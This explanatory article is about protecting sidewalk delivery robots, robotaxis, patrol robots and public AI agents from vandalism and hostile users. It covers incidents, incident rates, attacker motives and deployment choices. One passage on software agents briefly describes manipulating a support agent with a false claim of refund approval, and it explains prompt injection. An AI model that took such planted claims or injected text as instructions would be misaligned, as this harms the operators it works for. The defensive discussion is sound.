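# Designing public robots and AI agents to withstand vandalism, abuse and hostile users

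## Kinds of attack on robots and agents in public

Public robots and AI agents work among strangers. A delivery robot shares the sidewalk with passersby, and a company's chat assistant answers anyone who writes in. Most people ignore the machine or use it as its owner intended, but some try to stop it, break it, trick it or make it look ridiculous. Whoever designs, runs or licenses such machines has to plan for this behavior.

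Around midnight on Saturday, March 28, 2026, someone kicked over an Uber Eats delivery robot at Juniper and Locust Streets in Center City Philadelphia. Security cameras on a passing karaoke trolley filmed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). The robot, a type that costs about $10,000, had been in the city for 18 days. These robots are supposed to be off the streets by 10 p.m., and Uber did not explain why this one was still out. Chebanenko (2026), in *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia*, adds that the robot fell at the second kick and that the pair who did it then set it back on its wheels. Police opened no investigation, though they said such vandalism could bring a charge of criminal mischief.

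Sidewalk delivery robots are the most frequent target in reports from 2026, but people also attack other machines. Robotaxis are self-driving cars that carry paying passengers; Waymo runs a large American fleet. Service and security robots include Knightscope's K5, a patrol robot about five feet tall that watches private property for signs of crime. Software agents are AI programs that act on requests, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. They have no body to damage, but any stranger can reach a public one at any hour.

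A hostile bystander is anyone other than the owner who is near the machine, or able to message it, and tries to stop, damage, mislead or humiliate it, whatever their reason. Robot abuse is a narrower term for persistent obstruction, insult or violence directed at a robot that goes beyond curiosity or a single test of its reactions. Protest can look the same on the robot's cameras, but it needs a different response.

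### What an attack defeats

Sorting attacks by which of the machine's functions fails is more useful to an engineer than sorting them by the attacker's mood, because each failure has its own remedy.

| What fails | On a robot | On a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Standing in its way, boxing it in with cones | Locking it out of an account or site it needs |
| Sensing | Covering or breaking cameras and distance sensors | Sending unreadable or corrupted files |
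| Structure | Kicking, tipping, arson | Sending input that crashes the program |
| Cargo | Stealing the meal, or the whole robot | Extracting money, discounts or private data |
| Judgement | Misleading words, gestures or signs | Misleading messages |
| Capacity | Placing sham orders, occupying support staff | Flooding it with requests |
| Public standing | Graffiti, mocking videos | Screenshots of embarrassing replies |

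Blocking is the easiest of these attacks, since a person only has to stand in the robot's way. On October 14, 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired communications professor, stood in front of an Uber Eats robot in Philadelphia until a crowd gathered and police came. She had done this before (Sottile, 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*). She estimates that she usually delays a robot by 10 to 15 minutes (Hindustan Times, *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*). She objects to the loss of delivery jobs, to the cameras and to machines taking over the sidewalk. Police cited her for disorderly conduct, and she plans to continue. A bored teenager could delay a robot just as long, but Marvin, unlike the teenager, has a complaint that the operator or the city could address.

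Coning means immobilising a self-driving car by placing a traffic cone on or around it. A man in Denver did this to Waymos in autumn 2026 before throwing eggs at them, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Coning works because the software gives way to cones, even though a cone could not physically hold a car. It therefore stops movement by exploiting judgement, and many other attacks also fit two rows of the table in this way.

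Vandalism can stop a robot from sensing its surroundings. Jacobs recalls in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate* that vandals smeared a patrol robot in San Francisco's Mission District with barbecue sauce. Sauce over a lens does not damage the motors, but a robot that cannot detect pedestrians should not move.

The attacks that make the news are mostly attacks on a robot's structure. In Hollister, California, in 2026, a cyclist stopped beside a robot that was surveying sidewalks for the city, knocked it onto its side and left. CBS News' *California pair accused of hitting, pouring beer on robots analyzing sidewalks* also describes another man who struck two of the survey robots and poured a liquid, probably beer, over one of them. Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’* mentions a video of a man in Miami who tried and failed to throw a delivery robot off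 a bridge. People have also thrown rocks at robotaxis and, in some cities, set them on fire.

Thieves may take a robot's cargo or the robot itself. Chua, on the technology site Tech360, discusses a viral video of people ransacking robots belonging to Serve Robotics, one of the larger American operators. 404 Media obtained a police report about a student who took a robot from another operator, Starship. Starship got the robot back safely and asked police not to charge the student, but later reversed that request, and the case ended in a felony charge.

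Software agents are most exposed to attacks on their judgement and capacity. A customer might falsely tell a shop's support agent that the manager has already approved a full refund, and the agent might pay it. Prompt injection is a more technical version of this lie, in which someone places text, speech or an image so that an AI system treats a stranger's words as its instructions. An attack on capacity needs no false or abusive messages. A prankster's script could open ten thousand conversations with the same agent at once and stop real customers from getting through. A delivery fleet can be overloaded in the same way if anyone can order robots and then cancel.

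People damage a robot's public image when they deface it or film it being mistreated. In March 2026 somebody wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on the front of a Philadelphia delivery robot, which kept driving around with the message on it. Futurism's *Bot Bashing* describes other cases, including a robot in Los Angeles that someone had smeared with faeces and one in Leeds, England, that two men threw into a bush. Videos of such attacks can draw a large audience even when the damage is small, and they can keep circulating after the robot is repaired. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement in a video captioned "Protecting the world from AI", which drew nearly 2.5 million views, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026).

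### Measuring whether a machine withstands attack

A machine that nobody bothers may just be lucky, or working on a quiet street. To withstand attack is to keep doing the job, safely, when people do interfere. Three measures capture most of this:

- Incident rate = hostile incidents ÷ units of work (deliveries, miles or conversations)
- Completion despite incidents = tasks completed despite an incident ÷ all tasks that met an incident
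- Availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

Serve and its competitor Coco logged nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles in Chicago in 2025, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. City records for that year show that one Coco robot had to be recovered from a canal in July and that people flipped three Serve robots in December, one of them mid-delivery. Counting each robot as one incident gives a rough rate of 4 ÷ 30,000, or about 1.3 per 10,000 miles. The rate halves if the three robots were flipped in a single spree that counts as one incident, and it falls further if the canal robot drove in by itself. The true rate may well be higher, because the total depends on what the companies chose to report.

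The unit of measurement matters as much. In Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026), Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, says that trouble arises on less than 1% of 100,000 trips. That rate can't be compared with the Chicago figure without knowing how long the trips were.

How often robots complete a delivery after someone interferes with it is the measure that companies are least likely to publish, and an overall success rate is no substitute. According to Jacobs, Kashani says that 99.8% of Serve's scheduled deliveries finish successfully. If people interfered with 1% of deliveries, at least four in five of those still arrived, which would be a good result. But if people interfered with only 0.2%, every one of those deliveries could have failed. A buyer or city that wants to know how tough the robots are has to ask for the success rate of the affected deliveries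 alone.

A partly disabled robot can still finish its task. With one camera covered, it may reach the door at half speed using the others. Engineers call this graceful degradation, meaning that the machine loses some functions under attack but keeps the essential ones and stays safe.

Availability is the share of planned working time in which the machine can do its job. Suppose a robot with a 12-hour working day, like those in Philadelphia, fails once every 300 working hours and is then out of service for 12 working hours. Its availability is 300 ÷ 312, or 96.2%. A tougher body that doubles the time between failures to 600 hours raises this to 98.0%. So does a faster crew that halves the repair time to 6 hours, because only the ratio of the two times matters. An operator can therefore choose whichever improvement is cheaper. Repair time starts when the robot stops, so it includes the time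 taken to notice the failure and to find, fetch and fix the robot. The Philadelphia robot that its attackers stood up again may have had a repair time of about a minute.

For software agents, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. An agent that takes twenty minutes to answer during a flood of requests still counts as available unless someone has set a limit on the wait.

An operator can make any one of these numbers look good. Keeping the robots on empty streets lowers the incident rate, and cancelling risky orders before they start raises the completion rate. Operators therefore have to report the numbers together, for the same streets and months.

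### The limit on self-protection

The machine may not injure people to protect itself, and this rule overrides all three measures. Without it, a robot that shoved past anyone in its path would score better than one that waited, because it would lose less time and so have higher availability.

The rule excludes electric shocks and ramming, and also less obvious responses, such as starting suddenly to throw off someone sitting on the lid. It allows the robot to sound an alarm at a harmless volume, record, call a person or stay put. Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 classes delivery robots as pedestrians and requires motorists to yield to them at crosswalks, but the robots must give way to people on foot and cyclists. The provision covers right of way and does not mention self-defence, but a robot that must yield to people presumably may not push them aside. Robots can also harm people who are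 not hostile. A man in Chicago said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot as he ran for a bus, though Serve said he walked away with no visible marks.

Because a robot may not injure people to protect itself, anyone willing to stand in its way can hold it up. Designers have to make up the lost time through routes, staffing and repair. The rule does not settle what a robotaxi should do when an attacker is standing in front of it and a frightened passenger is inside, because the car would then be protecting a person. A software agent can harm people in other ways. It may refuse an abusive user or end the conversation, but it may not threaten the user or publish their address.

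### From hitchBOT to the fleets of 2026

Philadelphia had a reputation for attacks on robots before delivery robots arrived there. hitchBOT was a talking robot that Canadian researchers built to hitchhike. It could not walk, so it depended on strangers to pick it up and drive it to the next place. It crossed Canada this way in 2014, then travelled through Germany and the Netherlands. Its only protection was that people liked it, which was enough in those three countries. In 2015 its makers sent it to the United States, where vandals in Philadelphia decapitated it soon after the trip began, ending the journey.

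Two years later a man attacked a K5 in Knightscope's parking lot, and the robot's alarms went off. Fortune (2017) reported that police arrested him for prowling and public intoxication.

These were single machines, and each attack was a curiosity. By October 2026, roughly 5,000 robots were delivering across the United States, mostly without incident, according to Dan Ives, a technology analyst quoted in The Business Times. The number should reach 8,000 within three years. Jacobs says Serve alone grew from about 100 robots to roughly 2,000 in a year. The companies work in at least 10 metropolitan areas, and people have attacked their robots in cities including Los Angeles, Miami, Philadelphia, Chicago and Sacramento.

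It is much harder to say how often or why these attacks happen than where they happen. There are few arrests and few statistics. A spokesperson for the Philadelphia police said that the department learns of an attack only if someone reports it, and Kashani described calls to the police as "very rare". The companies have the camera footage and repair bills, so a city that wants an incident rate will have to get it from them, preferably as a condition of the permit.

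## Estimating how often attacks will come, from whom and why

An operator that has not yet put a robot on the street has no incident data of its own, so its first estimate has to rely on another operator's rate. One rate that is still cited comes from Kiwibot, a startup that began delivering food to students in Berkeley, California, in 2017, using robots about the size of a picnic basket. The company reported vandalism on about 1,600 of 80,000 deliveries, or 2%.

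### Where the 2% comes from

The 2% figure comes from a single source, Kiwibot's chief executive Felipe Chávez, who gave it around the end of 2019 to the reporter who wrote The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?* Her article opens with an email in which Kiwibot seemed to announce its closure. The Spoon's *Updated* (2019) printed that email on December 2. In it, Kiwibot reported more than 80,000 orders since it started a little over two years earlier, so the 2% is an average over the whole life of the service up to then. Wilkins, in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*, repeats the figure as if it came from 2020.

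Workers in Colombia supervised the robots remotely, so someone was often able to notice an attack. What Chávez counted as vandalism is unclear, but most of it must have been minor. Wilkins puts the price of a Kiwibot at $2,500, so wrecking 1,600 of them would have cost $4 million, twice the $2 million that The Spoon reports the company had raised. The same people were also behind some of the incidents, since Chávez had to arrange a meeting with a group of high-school skaters who kept harassing the robots.

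Newer operator figures are lower, but they measure different things. Serve's "less than 1%" of 100,000 trips, from April 2026, is the closest match to Kiwibot's rate. Its chief executive also told Business Insider (2026) that 11 of 10,000 recent deliveries were incomplete, including those caused by falls and infrastructure problems as well as human interference. That 0.11% leaves out attacks that did not stop a delivery.

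Starship's chief executive, Ahti Heinla, told Business Insider that nobody had stolen a robot in more than nine million deliveries, and that people interfere so rarely that the company does not track it as a major metric. Without close tracking, it is hard for the company to know how rare interference is. A student was also charged with a felony after taking a Starship robot, so Heinla's claim of no thefts presumably excludes robots that were recovered.

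Small damage is the easiest to miss, because few people would film it or call the police about it. Avride, which makes the Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia, fitted its machines with a pole about 2.5 feet tall that carries a red flag and a light. Passersby bent the poles out of curiosity or malice, and sometimes snapped them, so often that Avride had to redesign them, according to Business Insider Japan's *AI配送ロボットの普及を阻むのは、歩行者のいたずらや信号機？*.

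A planner could take incidents on 2% of deliveries as the bad case, Serve's ceiling of 1% as the middle case and 0.1% as a hopeful guess. For ten robots making 20 deliveries a day each, that means four incidents a day, two a day, or one every five days. An operator expecting four a day needs a repair crew on standby, but one expecting an incident every five days only needs someone to call.

### Replacing the borrowed rate with a measured one

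A pilot soon gives a better estimate than any figure borrowed from elsewhere, but an early run without incidents can mislead. If the true incident rate is r, the chance of completing 1,000 deliveries without an incident is (1 − r)^1000. That chance is about 5% when r is 0.3%, so a pilot of 1,000 deliveries without incidents cannot rule out a rate of three per thousand. Six incidents in 1,000 deliveries give an estimated rate of 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.3%.

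This arithmetic assumes that incidents are independent, but they are not. The Berkeley skaters, for example, came back. Crowds cause larger clusters of incidents, often on predictable dates. During Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, people surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and set off fireworks inside it (Mollman, 2024). A late-night crowd in Los Angeles attacked a delivery robot after the 2025 World Series, and a crowd attack also took place in Philadelphia over St. Patrick's Day weekend. Operators should therefore estimate attack rates separately for ordinary days and crowd nights, because a pilot that misses the crowd nights will produce too low an estimate.

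Novelty may have the opposite effect. Donald Hantula, a psychologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, told Billy Penn (2026) that the Uber Eats robots are "the new cool thing on the block", and that some vandalism happens whatever the target. If he is right, attacks will be more frequent in the first weeks in a city than in the months after. He also thinks that vandals would otherwise have picked bus stops and street signs, so before launch operators could easily check the city's records of broken bus shelters and graffiti along each planned route. Nobody seems to have tested whether those records predict attacks on robots.

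### Why police records undercount

Police have very few figures on attacks against robots because they depend on reports, and a robot's owner often chooses not to make one. Semafor reports that Serve does not call the police or try to identify the attacker unless the situation is dangerous. Serve's chief executive told The Business Times that the company would rather not use police resources on such incidents.

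Waymo, by contrast, works with law enforcement to pursue people who damage its cars, its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in October 2025 (O'Kane, 2025, *Waymo co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism*). Starship called the police when somebody painted "off our streets" on two of its robots in Sheffield, England. Two cities where people treat robots the same way could therefore have very different police statistics, depending on which company operates there.

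Arrests are an even worse guide to how often attacks happen. In July 2024, San Francisco prosecutors charged one man with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymos, so a single case covered 17 damaged cars.

Public records and company counts can differ greatly. Chicago's records for 2025 suggest about 1.3 incidents per 10,000 miles. If we assume, for illustration, that each delivery covers a mile, Kiwibot's rate in Berkeley is 200 per 10,000 miles, roughly 150 times as high. Berkeley may have been rougher than Chicago, but a difference that large is hard to believe. Much of the gap probably comes from incidents that nobody reported to the city.

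Attacks on software agents are also easy to undercount. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) warns that attacks on a robot's intelligence will be harder to notice than physical attacks, which are easy to detect because the robot stops working. When a support agent pays a false refund claim, its logs look like those of a legitimate refund. The operator has to audit a sample of completed conversations to find such cases, and the number it finds is a minimum.

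### What a rate costs

The expected cost of attacks per delivery is the incident rate multiplied by the average cost of an incident. At an incident rate of 2%, an average repair of $300 adds $6 to every delivery, and a $30 cleaning adds 60 cents. Both prices are illustrative because operators do not publish their repair bills.

Real incidents vary in severity. If one in ten needs the $300 repair and the other nine need only the cleaning, the average incident costs $57. If incidents occur on 2% of deliveries, that adds $1.14 to each delivery. Total losses should be counted separately. Losing one $10,000 robot in every 10,000 deliveries adds another dollar per delivery. These figures exclude refunded meals, the remote operator's time and the days the robot spends in the workshop.

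Serve and Coco both told Semafor that abuse is not a notable cost, but that depends on the comparison. If Serve's 100,000 trips were a year's work and 1% of them led to a $300 repair, repairs would cost $300,000 a year. The Business Times reported that Serve lost more than $100 million last year on revenue of $2.7 million, so the repairs would equal less than 0.3% of its loss but about 11% of its revenue.

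The starting estimate of how often abuse will occur is much higher for a software agent than for a robot, but a typical incident does much less damage, since an insult needs no repair. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) cites earlier research in which abuse made up between 10% and more than 40% of what people said to artificial agents. Those agents were far cruder than today's, so the range is only a rough guide. An operator learns more by separately counting messages that try to get money or private data, or to change the agent's instructions.

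### Play, money and an audience

An operator can set a budget from the attack rate, but deciding how to spend it requires some idea of who the attackers are and what they want.

Researchers have looked most closely at children. One team placed a social robot in the hallway of a shopping mall, where children insulted it, repeatedly blocked its path and sometimes kicked and punched it. Over 13 days, the team obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged 5 to 9 whose abuse was serious. Most had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed abusing it, and they considered it human-like. About half believed that it could perceive what they were doing.

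Those answers give reason to doubt that children will go easy on a robot once they see it as a creature. But they come only from children who had attacked the robot, so they cannot show how those children differed from the ones who walked past. A young child who has just attacked a robot may also not tell an adult everything.

Two members of that team, working with a third researcher, later traced how such attacks build up. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, began with nine children who had seriously abused a robot, and followed each from first sight of it until leaving. From these cases they drew a model with four stages, each with its own trigger:

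1. Approach. A child is more likely to come up to the robot when other children are already there.
2. Mild abuse. This tends to follow when another child is doing it.
3. Physical abuse. Again, another child usually does it first.
4. Severe abuse. Children go further when another child joins in, or when others encourage them.

The researchers then checked the triggers against recordings. They used 12 hours with 522 children for the first three stages and, for the last stage, 40 hours with 363 children who had physically abused the robot. All the triggers correlated with the behaviour that the model predicted. These correlations do not show that children copy each other, because children who like rough play may simply arrive together. Still, the model suggests that the time to act is before a second child joins in. In Osaka, Brščić and colleagues programmed a robot to move away when abuse looked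 likely.

In the second set of recordings, about nine children an hour were physically abusive, a rate far above any that delivery companies report. The researchers may have chosen busy hours, but a robot that spends its day among unsupervised children needs its own estimate of abuse.

Lindsay Ouellette, a social psychologist who wrote her doctoral dissertation at Temple on attacks on delivery robots, asked college students what it would take for them to kick one. One in five said they would consider aggression for $100. According to Billy Penn, she was comparing instrumental violence, in which the attacker kicks the robot to gain something such as money, with moral violence, in which the attacker thinks the robot deserves it because it is malfunctioning or in the way. Ouellette expected the malfunctioning robot to provoke more aggression, but found that the reward provoked more.

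She concludes in Temple Now (2026) that situations drive this behaviour more than bad character does. The one-in-five figure is a poor forecast of how often people will attack robots on the street, because students risk nothing by answering a survey and passersby are rarely offered $100 to kick a robot. Her ranking of motives is more useful than the percentage. An operator that only makes its robots less annoying addresses the weaker of the two motives, though it should still do so because an annoying robot also harms people who would never kick it. Making the robot look more human did not reduce aggression in her experiments.

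Online video can reward attackers who would gain nothing on the street. Ouellette counts status and attention as instrumental motives alongside money, and the World Series attack drew more than 700,000 views. Late in 2025 a robotics company sued the livestreamer IShowSpeed for damaging its robot during a broadcast. Professional streamers earn money from views, so his situation is closer to Ouellette's $100 question than a drunk person's is.

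Videos of attacks may also create new attackers. Oravec argues in *Rage against robots* that shared clips let viewers take part vicariously and could prompt copycat attacks. This is plausible, and it resembles the encouragement that pushed the mall children into severe abuse, but no one has measured the effect. An operator with a few months of incident logs could estimate it by comparing the weeks before and after a local video spreads.

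Some attackers seem to want only the thrill. Videos from Chinatown show the crowd cheering as somebody starts hitting the Waymo's windows with a skateboard. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, says in the lab's *Waymos’ lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (2025) that the cars are "more thrilling to vandalize than a mailbox". He doubts that people would do the same to something that felt more like a person. The mall children are evidence against this, at least for the young, and so is the man in Moscow who attacked a robot with a baseball bat while it pleaded for help.

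### Character or politics

Strait and colleagues examined whether characteristics of the attacker could explain the abuse. They picked 40 Twitter users who had written to Bina48 or Sophia, two well-known robots with accounts there. Half of the users had been abusive to the robot. The researchers then read the 50 tweets that each user had posted closest in time to that message. Users who abused the robots were abusive in 15% of these surrounding tweets, compared with 3% for the others.

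On this account, bystanders who are hostile to robots are mostly hostile people in general. Strait and colleagues caution that a passing bad mood would produce the same pattern, since all the tweets came from around the same time. The sample is also small and includes only tweets, and insulting Sophia on Twitter carries none of the risk of tipping over a robot in front of its cameras.

*Robot Vandalism* (2026), a paper from that year's Human-Robot Interaction conference in Edinburgh, criticizes researchers in the field for usually treating vandalism as senseless or immoral and then trying to fix it with better design or public education. Drawing on sociological theories of vandalism, the paper proposes that some destruction is ideological or political, a way for people to express a position or get something done. It bases this argument on three cases, beginning with the Waymos that burned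 in Los Angeles in June 2025.

Protesters against federal immigration raids smashed the windows of a row of Waymos parked in downtown Los Angeles, slashed their tyres, sprayed them with slogans against the immigration agency ICE and set them on fire (de Guzman and Sutherland, 2025, *Why Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles*). People vandalised at least six Waymos across the county, and the company suspended service in the area. Burning lithium-ion batteries give off toxic hydrogen fluoride, which endangered firefighters and anyone standing nearby.

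People disagree about why the cars were attacked. Critics of Waymo point to its cameras, and de Guzman and Sutherland note that the Los Angeles police had obtained footage from a Waymo for an unrelated hit-and-run case. The New Republic's *The Symbolic Power of Burning Waymo Robotaxis* calls it "no accident" that the burned vehicles were driverless. Waymo told CBS News that it did not believe its cars were intentionally targeted, and that they happened to be there. The Wall Street Journal reported a third explanation, that protesters wanted to obstruct traffic. If so, the attack was political but not about robots.

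Waymo has an interest in people believing its account, but the slogans on the cars do concern ICE. It would help to know whether ordinary cars parked on the same streets were left undamaged. Whether people use the cars as a barricade or attack them as a symbol, an operator's immediate response is to move them before the march arrives.

The attacks also show that a rate alone is a poor guide to political risk. Waymo had passed 10 million paid rides by the end of May 2025, according to Mathews (2025). Six cars are very few against that total, but the attacks on them were enough to shut down service in part of one of Waymo's largest cities. Attacks like these are better planned for as scenarios, each with its own consequences, than included in an average.

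In the second case, vandals smeared a K5 with barbecue sauce in San Francisco in 2017. The Bold Italic reports that an animal shelter was using the robot for security and gave it up after repeated vandalism. If the attackers wanted it gone, they succeeded, so "senseless" is a poor description of what they did. Kate Darling, an MIT researcher who studies people's emotional ties to robots, suggested in the same article that hostility toward robots in the Bay Area may come more from tension over gentrification than from the robots themselves.

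hitchBOT, the third case, fits less well. It took nobody's job and patrolled nobody's street.

The political and psychological accounts can both be right. A grievance shared by thousands of people leads only a few of them to break anything, and those few may well be aggressive elsewhere too. Neither account includes an estimate of the share of attacks that are political, which is the number a planner would most like to have. Three cases that researchers chose because they suit the argument can establish that political attacks exist, but not how common they are. Strait and colleagues compared averages, which cannot show whether a particular attacker had a reason.

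An operator can start to estimate the missing number by recording, for every incident, whether the attacker left a slogan or stated a demand, whether anyone was filming, whether children were present, whether food was missing, and whether earlier reports mention the same person or street corner.

### Matching the response to the motive

Fear of losing jobs to robots is worth listing as a separate motive, although the evidence that it leads to violence is thin. Ouellette found that telling people about workers displaced by robots did not make them more willing to attack a robot. But her participants were not couriers, whose livelihood is at stake. Eunisses Hernandez, a Los Angeles councilwoman whose district has many of the robots, believes that frustrated residents are lashing out at them. Coco says that every ten of its robots create one engineering job, but this is unlikely to reassure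 couriers who are not engineers.

Some grudges are against one company, which can settle them. In Berkeley, residents resented the robots for blocking sidewalks and filming pedestrians, and the student government passed a bill condemning the pay of the robots' supervisors in Colombia, who earned less than $2 an hour. Chávez said he was reviewing the wages. He also put his own phone number on the robots, as The Spoon reports, so angry pedestrians could call him instead of kicking them. At Arizona State University, a Starship robot knocked down a university employee, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. According to 404 Media, the company offered her its insurance details and promo codes for the delivery service. The insurance details were useful, but the promo codes were badly timed.

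Punishing a peaceful protester can draw more attention to the protest. After police arrested Carolyn Marvin for standing in front of a robot, even the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported her objection to lost delivery jobs, in *Pensionară de 78 de ani, încătușată deoarece a blocat un robot*. Waiting 15 minutes for her to leave would have drawn less attention.

The table below is based on these studies and incidents, plus some common sense. No one has tested most of the countermeasures against a specific motive, so each entry is a first guess that operators should check against their own logs.

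| Motive | Likely to work | Likely to backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Play | Leaving before a group forms; dull, predictable reactions; staying near parents or staff | Funny or dramatic reactions, which reward curiosity; a siren that children can set off at will |
| Thrill | Keeping robots off the streets on festival and match nights; collecting a fallen robot quickly | Boasting that the robot is unbreakable; reposting videos of attacks |
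| Theft | Locks, location tracking, visible cameras and an alarm | Leaving a stalled robot out overnight; publicising that the company never calls the police |
| Job fear | Talks with couriers before launch; local jobs that they could actually take | Claiming that the robots threaten nobody's job; relying on a cute face |
| Protest | Moving machines away from marches; answering the specific demand, such as limits on sharing video with police | Arresting people who block peacefully; treating every critic as a vandal |
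| Personal grudge | A phone number that a person answers; an apology, compensation and a changed route | Promo codes; automated replies; sending the same robot past the same door the next day |

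## Choosing where to deploy and getting the public's consent

Several responses in that table, such as keeping robots away from marches or talking to couriers before launch, depend on decisions an operator makes before the first delivery. It has to choose its streets and hours, the number of robots, whether a person walks beside them, and whose agreement to seek. A robot is probably safest on a quiet street at ten in the morning with a staff member in sight, but that arrangement brings few customers and a high wage bill.

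### Streets and hours

Busy places bring orders, but also more people who might interfere. In autumn 2021, students from San José State University followed Kiwibots for 12 hours, staying far enough back not to affect how passersby behaved. They spent nine hours downtown, where the sidewalks were wide and the robots kept to a fixed route, and three in a crowded shopping mall with many families. Alexander (2022), in *Robots Among Us*, reports that almost 40% of the encounters they recorded happened in the mall, about twice the hourly rate downtown. In both places, people most often took pictures. The next most common reaction was to get in the robot's way, by accident or on purpose, but nobody vandalised a robot.

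Twelve hours is too short to prove much. If the robots made two deliveries an hour, the students saw about 24. At the 2% incident rate that Kiwibot reported in Berkeley, the chance of seeing no vandalism in 24 deliveries is 0.98^24, or about 62%.

The pace of a street also matters when choosing a site. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) describes more than 120 hours of fieldwork over two weeks in two districts of Seoul, much of it spent walking alongside delivery robots. In the business district, office workers looking at their phones nearly collided with the robots, and few people engaged with them. In a slower, more residential district, some people playfully blocked the robots or touched their sensors. An operator choosing between two such sites would need to prepare for accidental collisions in the first and deliberate interference in the second.

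Choosing operating hours involves a similar trade-off. Shop owners in Seoul stopped taking robot orders at their busiest times, when it was easier to serve only the customers in front of them. One of the robots' operators said the team finished at 5 p.m., which avoids late-night drinkers but gives up most dinner orders. Operators also have to keep to curfews. The robot that someone kicked over in Philadelphia was operating after its curfew.

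Robots travel most easily on wide, smooth, well-maintained streets, but a fleet that keeps to them will miss part of the city. People interviewed by the San José students expected the worst sidewalks to be in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, where residents without cars might need deliveries most. A city can reasonably let a pilot start on easy streets, but it should then ask when the service will reach the others. In Glendale, a suburb of Los Angeles, Councilmember Alek Bartrosouf objected to limiting a pilot to one area because all businesses should be able to take part.

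### How many robots

Alexander points out that delivery robots can bring significant economic and environmental benefits only in large numbers. But people in Chicago's Lincoln Park, who found the robots cute at first, became uneasy as more arrived, according to World Journal's *芝加哥街頭外送機器人愈來愈多 安全問題引議*. Serve and Coco together had about 100 robots in the city, or roughly one for every 27,000 Chicagoans, so people must have been reacting to the robots' concentration in a few neighbourhoods.

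An incident in Chicago made that concentration visible to the public and lost the operator goodwill, even though nobody had attacked a robot. On August 31, 2026, a woman out running filmed several Coco robots clustered on the sidewalk. Coco apologised and said that a deployment error had made them reroute at the same time as they left their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). By then the video had gone viral, and residents were complaining about blocked sidewalks, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026).

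Cities usually cap the number of robots per operator. Glendale allows two operators 30 each (Butcher, *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*). Such a cap does not limit how many robots use the same street. If all 60 made 20 deliveries a day, and half of the outbound and return trips used one boulevard over a 12-hour day, a robot would pass any point on it every 36 seconds. Real traffic is far lower. Serve told the council that it had made 20,000 deliveries in Glendale since January 2025 (Butcher, *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*), an average of fewer than 40 a day as of July 2026. A limit on passes per hour on the busiest blocks would still protect pedestrians better than a limit on fleet size, while letting operators expand elsewhere.

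### A person beside the robot

There is little evidence that having an attendant next to a robot deters attacks, though it seems very likely to. Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010) watched how people behaved towards robots at a public demonstration in South Korea for their paper *How safe are service robots in urban environments? Bullying a robot*. People come to a demonstration to see the robots, so their behaviour there is a poor guide to behaviour on an ordinary street. To measure the deterrent effect, an operator has to run the same robots on the same streets with and without an attendant.

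That comparison is feasible. Suppose 2% of unattended deliveries have an incident and a minder cuts this to 0.5%. Detecting that difference with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power takes about 860 deliveries of each kind. Ten robots each making 20 deliveries a day would complete both sets in about nine days. Since incidents cluster, the operator should alternate attended and unattended days over several weeks.

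New York's police had a chance to make this comparison with the Knightscope K5 patrol robot, which began working in the Times Square subway station in September 2023. Two officers had to accompany it at all times. Police1 reports that Mayor Eric Adams suggested they were there to prevent people from vandalising the robot, and promised that the escort would stop when the pilot ended. The police later confirmed that the pilot was complete, but the patrol had ended too, and the K5 stood in a vacant storefront in the station (1010 WINS's *NYPD robot ends patrol of Times Square subway station*).

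The escort protected the robot, so the deployment didn't show how it would fare alone. The K5 may not have faced much risk anyway, since a security officer who worked nearby said he rarely saw it away from its charging point, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*. Knightscope disputed that the police had retired the robot for good. The arrangement was also uneconomical. Officials had expected to pay about $12,250 for seven months, or $1,750 a month, and two police officers earn more than that monthly fee in about a week.

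A delivery company has the same problem at a smaller scale. Paying a minder an illustrative $20 an hour for a 12-hour day costs $240, or $12 per delivery if the robot makes 20 a day. Attacks cost about $2 per delivery in the earlier illustrative figures, including lost robots, even at the pessimistic 2% rate. A minder would have to watch six robots at once and prevent every attack on them for the avoided damage to cover the wage. Minders make sense for a few weeks, while the operator is learning where its robots get stuck and residents want somebody to talk to.

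In Seoul, Cheon and Shin found field operators in casual clothes and face masks trailing food delivery robots, ready to change a route or take over the controls. These minders hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their food. Hidden minders don't deter abuse, so the company or agency running the service gets a fair picture of how people treat a robot that seems to be alone. But it will overestimate how well the robot copes, because help is always seconds away. Residents who agree to an autonomous service after watching one with hidden minders also haven't seen what they are agreeing to. Whoever runs the service should tell the public about the minders, and either leave incidents they resolved out of its completion figures or count them separately.

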